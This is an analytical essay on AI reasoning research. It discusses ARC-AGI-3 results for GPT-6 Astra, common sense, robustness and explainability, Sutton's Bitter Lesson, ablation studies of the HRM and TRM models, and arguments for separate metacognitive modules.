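| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

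ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the most detailed account of how a model plays. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels. It kept track of each game in its own shorthand, recording the turn, the player's position and direction, and what the player was carrying. When it could also run code, it wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, these included a route finder, a model of the patrols and a program that compared its predictions with what happened.

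This is strong evidence of causal reasoning, since the model had to discover what its actions did and then used that knowledge to plan. But the games pose an easy kind of causal problem. ARC Prize notes that they are deterministic and closed-ended, so an action has the same effect whenever the situation is the same. Judging whether a drug works is harder, because a patient who recovers after taking it might have recovered anyway.

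#### What brought the change?

Part of the gain came from letting models retain their earlier work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of preserving GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations. That model had scored 7.78 percent on the semi-private games and 13.33 percent on the public ones, and tripling either score gives at most 40 percent. Much of the jump to 99.9 percent must therefore come from the newer model, whose improvement OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

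On this test, keeping a record of earlier work made more difference than reasoning longer at each step, so the amount of deliberation mattered less than dual-process theory might suggest. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none". In the standard set-up, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on the effort setting.

### Common sense

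In 2020, researchers often tested common sense with Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns a reader can interpret only by knowing something about the world. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. The best language models already got about nine in ten of the original set right, but few researchers concluded that the models had common sense.

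Common sense is hard to score because it covers so much. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) counts as common sense basic knowledge of space, time, causality, objects and other living beings, and the ability to abstract from particulars and make analogies. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) criticized AI researchers for never having studied the subject as a whole, and current tests still measure it in pieces. ARC-AGI-3 covers one piece, with games that assume only the kind of basic knowledge listed above. BrainBench (2026) covers others, and longer reasoning made models worse on some of its questions about everyday physics.

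*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) also warns that a reasoning model's answers on human topics, such as behavioural psychology, may look carefully reasoned and still be badly wrong. Models have gained a good deal of common sense since GPT-2, mostly through training on more data, but no test shows how much they still lack.

### Robustness and explainability

A robust system keeps working when something unimportant changes. GPT-3 failed this test in 2022, when reordering the cards in a logic puzzle changed its answer. The clearest failure in 2026 is on ARC-AGI-3, where the same model's score differs by 30 points or more between the two columns, depending on the software around it.

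ARC Prize thinks that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, with only its own notes. But a person who forgot everything except a few notes after every move would also play badly, so the lower score in that set-up partly reflects the memory limit. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the robustness of the model's abilities the key question and expects it to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

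Explainability may have got worse. Booch and colleagues expected it to come from deliberate reasoning, and models now write out reasons and notes that people can read. But the highest ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on preserved reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. Marcus adds that GPT-6 Astra appears harder to monitor than earlier systems, and that little is known about how it works.

Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, took the opposite approach. Their program, AlexNot, has no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids, and pattern-matchers for basic concepts guide the search. A person can read every step. AlexNot scored 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 per task. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it reached 31.53 percent on the leaderboard,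 a third of what the best systems now score.

### The Bitter Lesson

AlexNot's design principles came from cognitive science. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives a reason to expect such systems to fall behind. Computation becomes exponentially cheaper, but researchers tend to design for the computers they have, where building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. This helps at first, but later the built-in knowledge limits the system, and a general method that can use more computation overtakes it.

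Sutton concluded from several decades of AI research that building in "how we think we think" fails in the end. Chess researchers tried to capture how people understand the game, but a program that relied on deep search beat the world champion in 1997. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned from self-play. In the 1970s, speech recognition systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical ones. In computer vision, neural networks that learn what to look for replaced systems programmed to look for edges and simple shapes.

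The pattern repeated on ARC-AGI-3 in a few months. Zeng and colleagues wrote software that made models work like physicists, writing each game's rules as a program, testing the program against past observations and using it to plan. The software raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33 to 95.35 percent. Some of the gain came from rerunning low-scoring games with more reasoning effort and keeping the better score, but the gain was still very large. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on the semi-private games without such software, and when it could run code, it built similar programs on its own.

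Marcus draws a different conclusion from the same model. He has argued for years that machines need explicit, symbolic models of the world, and he regards Astra's shorthand as vindication. Both conclusions can be right. Marcus was right that such models are useful, but he argued in 2020 that engineers would have to provide for them in the design, and Astra apparently learned to build them through general training.

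#### How far does the lesson reach?

Sutton's argument leaves room for some ideas about minds, because he recommends building in methods that can discover things, above all search and learning. Expert Iteration, the training loop inspired by dual-process theory, consists of search and learning and improves with more computation. SOFAI's slow solver in the grid imitates human choice, including its inconsistencies, which more computation would not remove. If Sutton is right, Expert Iteration's use of dual-process theory should last, but SOFAI's imitation of human choice should not.

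One of Sutton's examples also has a biological origin. He lists convolution, in which a network applies the same small filter across a whole image, among the few ideas that modern vision systems still use. Kunihiko Fukushima built an early network of this type in 1980 and modelled it on findings about the visual cortex.

DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that Sutton's lesson keeps holding but asks how wide a range of problems it applies to, much as Marcus had objected that Sutton's cases were closed ones. Mathematics, programming and ARC-AGI-3 games resemble chess in that a program can check the result and training can use millions of attempts. Flu forecasting after a sudden change has few examples to learn from and no way to generate more, and a rule that used one number beat Google's large model at this task.

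### How to tell whether a theory caused a success

A system inspired by a theory may work for reasons unrelated to the theory. Researchers can check this with an ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a system and leaves the rest unchanged. If performance hardly changes, the part taken from the theory was not responsible. They can also build a system that ignores the theory but uses the same data and computation. If it performs as well, the theory's design has no special advantage. They can also read what the designers wrote about their sources. If a system was compared to System 2 only after it worked, the theory did not contribute to its design.

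The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is one of the few systems for which all this evidence exists. Sapient, a company in Singapore, released it in June 2025. HRM was inspired by the brain's organisation rather than a theory of decision making, but it has a similar division into fast and slow parts. A small, fast network updates its internal state several times, then a slow planning network updates its own, and the cycle repeats to produce an answer. An outer loop feeds the result back in up to 16 times to refine it. With only 27 million parameters, HRM solved 41 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

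*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) names three design principles taken from the brain: processing at several levels, a different speed at each level, and feedback connections that allow repeated refinement.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* then tested HRM's parts. Replacing the fast and slow networks with one ordinary network of the same size lowered the score by only about five points and reduced computation. The outer loop mattered much more. Running it twice instead of once added 13 points, and running it eight times instead of once doubled the score. Poggio Lab describes a similar test on Sudoku, in which eight identical layers did about as well as four fast and four slow ones. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists further studies that reached the same conclusion.

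Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, built the rival. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps the loop, drops the biological reasoning and uses one network with two layers. These are results on very hard Sudoku puzzles, after training on about 1,000 examples:

| | Puzzles solved | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% | 27 million |
| TRM | 87.4% | 5 million |
| TRM with separate fast and slow networks | 82.4% | 10 million |
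| TRM with HRM's training shortcut | 56.5% | 5 million |

Splitting the network in two made TRM worse. The shortcut in the last row adjusts the networks using only the final steps of each cycle, which saves memory and is supposed to be closer to how brains learn. Most of TRM's advantage comes from dropping this shortcut.

The outer loop is one useful idea that did come from the brain, where it corresponds to the principle of feedback connections. But an earlier network, the Universal Transformer, already had such a loop, so engineers could have found it without studying the brain.

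Neither model generalises as flexibly as people do. Each puzzle has a label, and the model learns during training which transformation goes with which label. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM solved no puzzles when the researchers replaced the label with a blank or a wrong one. About 11 points of its score came from voting across its answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle.

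The same questions give mixed answers for systems that drew on theories of decision making:

| System | What the designers cited | Did the borrowed part matter? | Did others manage without the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Iteration | dual-process theory | yes, the search was far stronger with the learned intuition | yes, in AlphaGo Zero |
| KTO | prospect theory | the flattening curve did in the original tests, loss aversion did not | yes, by treating the task as classification |
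| SOFAI in the grid | fast and slow thinking, metacognition | unclear, because results changed with the settings | yes, ordinary reinforcement learning did about as well |

Expert Iteration is the strongest candidate for a success for psychology. The theory was not necessary, but it may have saved the designers time, because a theory can point engineers to one good design among many. This benefit is real but hard to measure, because no one records the ideas that a theory led engineers to try and abandon.

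### Do human and machine judgement still differ in kind?

A machine can match people's results by different means. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, distinguish human-level intelligence, which concerns results, from human-like intelligence, which concerns processes, and neither implies the other. They distrust benchmarks because a score reflects both a system's ability to learn and what it met in training. They cite ARC-AGI-2 as a test that resists memorisation, on which systems that had mastered its predecessor were scoring in the low single digits. Systems have since scored above 90 percent on it. ARC-AGI-3 partly answers their objection to benchmarks, because agents have to learn the rules of its games as they play.

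Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models differ from people at each of seven stages of judgement, including causal reasoning and metacognition. For example, someone who hears "say that again and see what happens" knows from the speaker's voice and face that it is a threat, while a model given only a transcript may take it as a neutral remark. They support the argument with examples and earlier research and report no new experiment.

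Their central claim is that a language model takes a random walk through a graph of likely word sequences and forms no beliefs or models of the world. This description of the walk is accurate, but it fits any system that produces text one token at a time, however it chooses each token. The network that learned long multiplication also wrote its answers digit by digit, and researchers found inside it the products and running sums that the calculation requires. GPT-6 Astra's predictions about games with unfamiliar rules are hard to explain unless it has some kind of model of those games.

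The argument is stronger for metacognition, because a model's trained confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar topics. But people's confidence can mislead in a similar way, so models and people may differ only in degree.

### The continuing case for separate metacognitive modules

Reasoning models now check and revise their own work without a separate module. In *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, Brodsky reports that Francesca Rossi of IBM, one of SOFAI's designers, still favours a separate module for judging answers because it lets a company change the rules without retraining the model, use different evaluators in different countries, and trace which solver handled each request. Rossi also says that one or two rounds of feedback are often enough to get a good answer from the fast solver, which saves energy.

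This argument differs from the one Booch and colleagues made in 2020, because Rossi now says the aim is to make AI "more responsible", not more human. The new argument does not depend on dual-process theory being true.

Experiments with SOFAI-LM and Dual-MP support the claim that a separate module can catch a fast solver's mistakes, but in both the module could check answers exactly. An evaluator that judges whether a reply respects a company's ethical policy cannot do this, and it may miss the same problems as the model it oversees, particularly if it is a language model itself. Subasioglu and Subasioglu recommend a separate layer that coordinates a machine's other parts, but they have not built one.

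Auditing is the more persuasive reason for using the module. A log of which solver answered and whether its answer passed the check is useful to an investigator even if the module does not improve accuracy. But if the solver was a neural network, the log would not show how it reached the answer.
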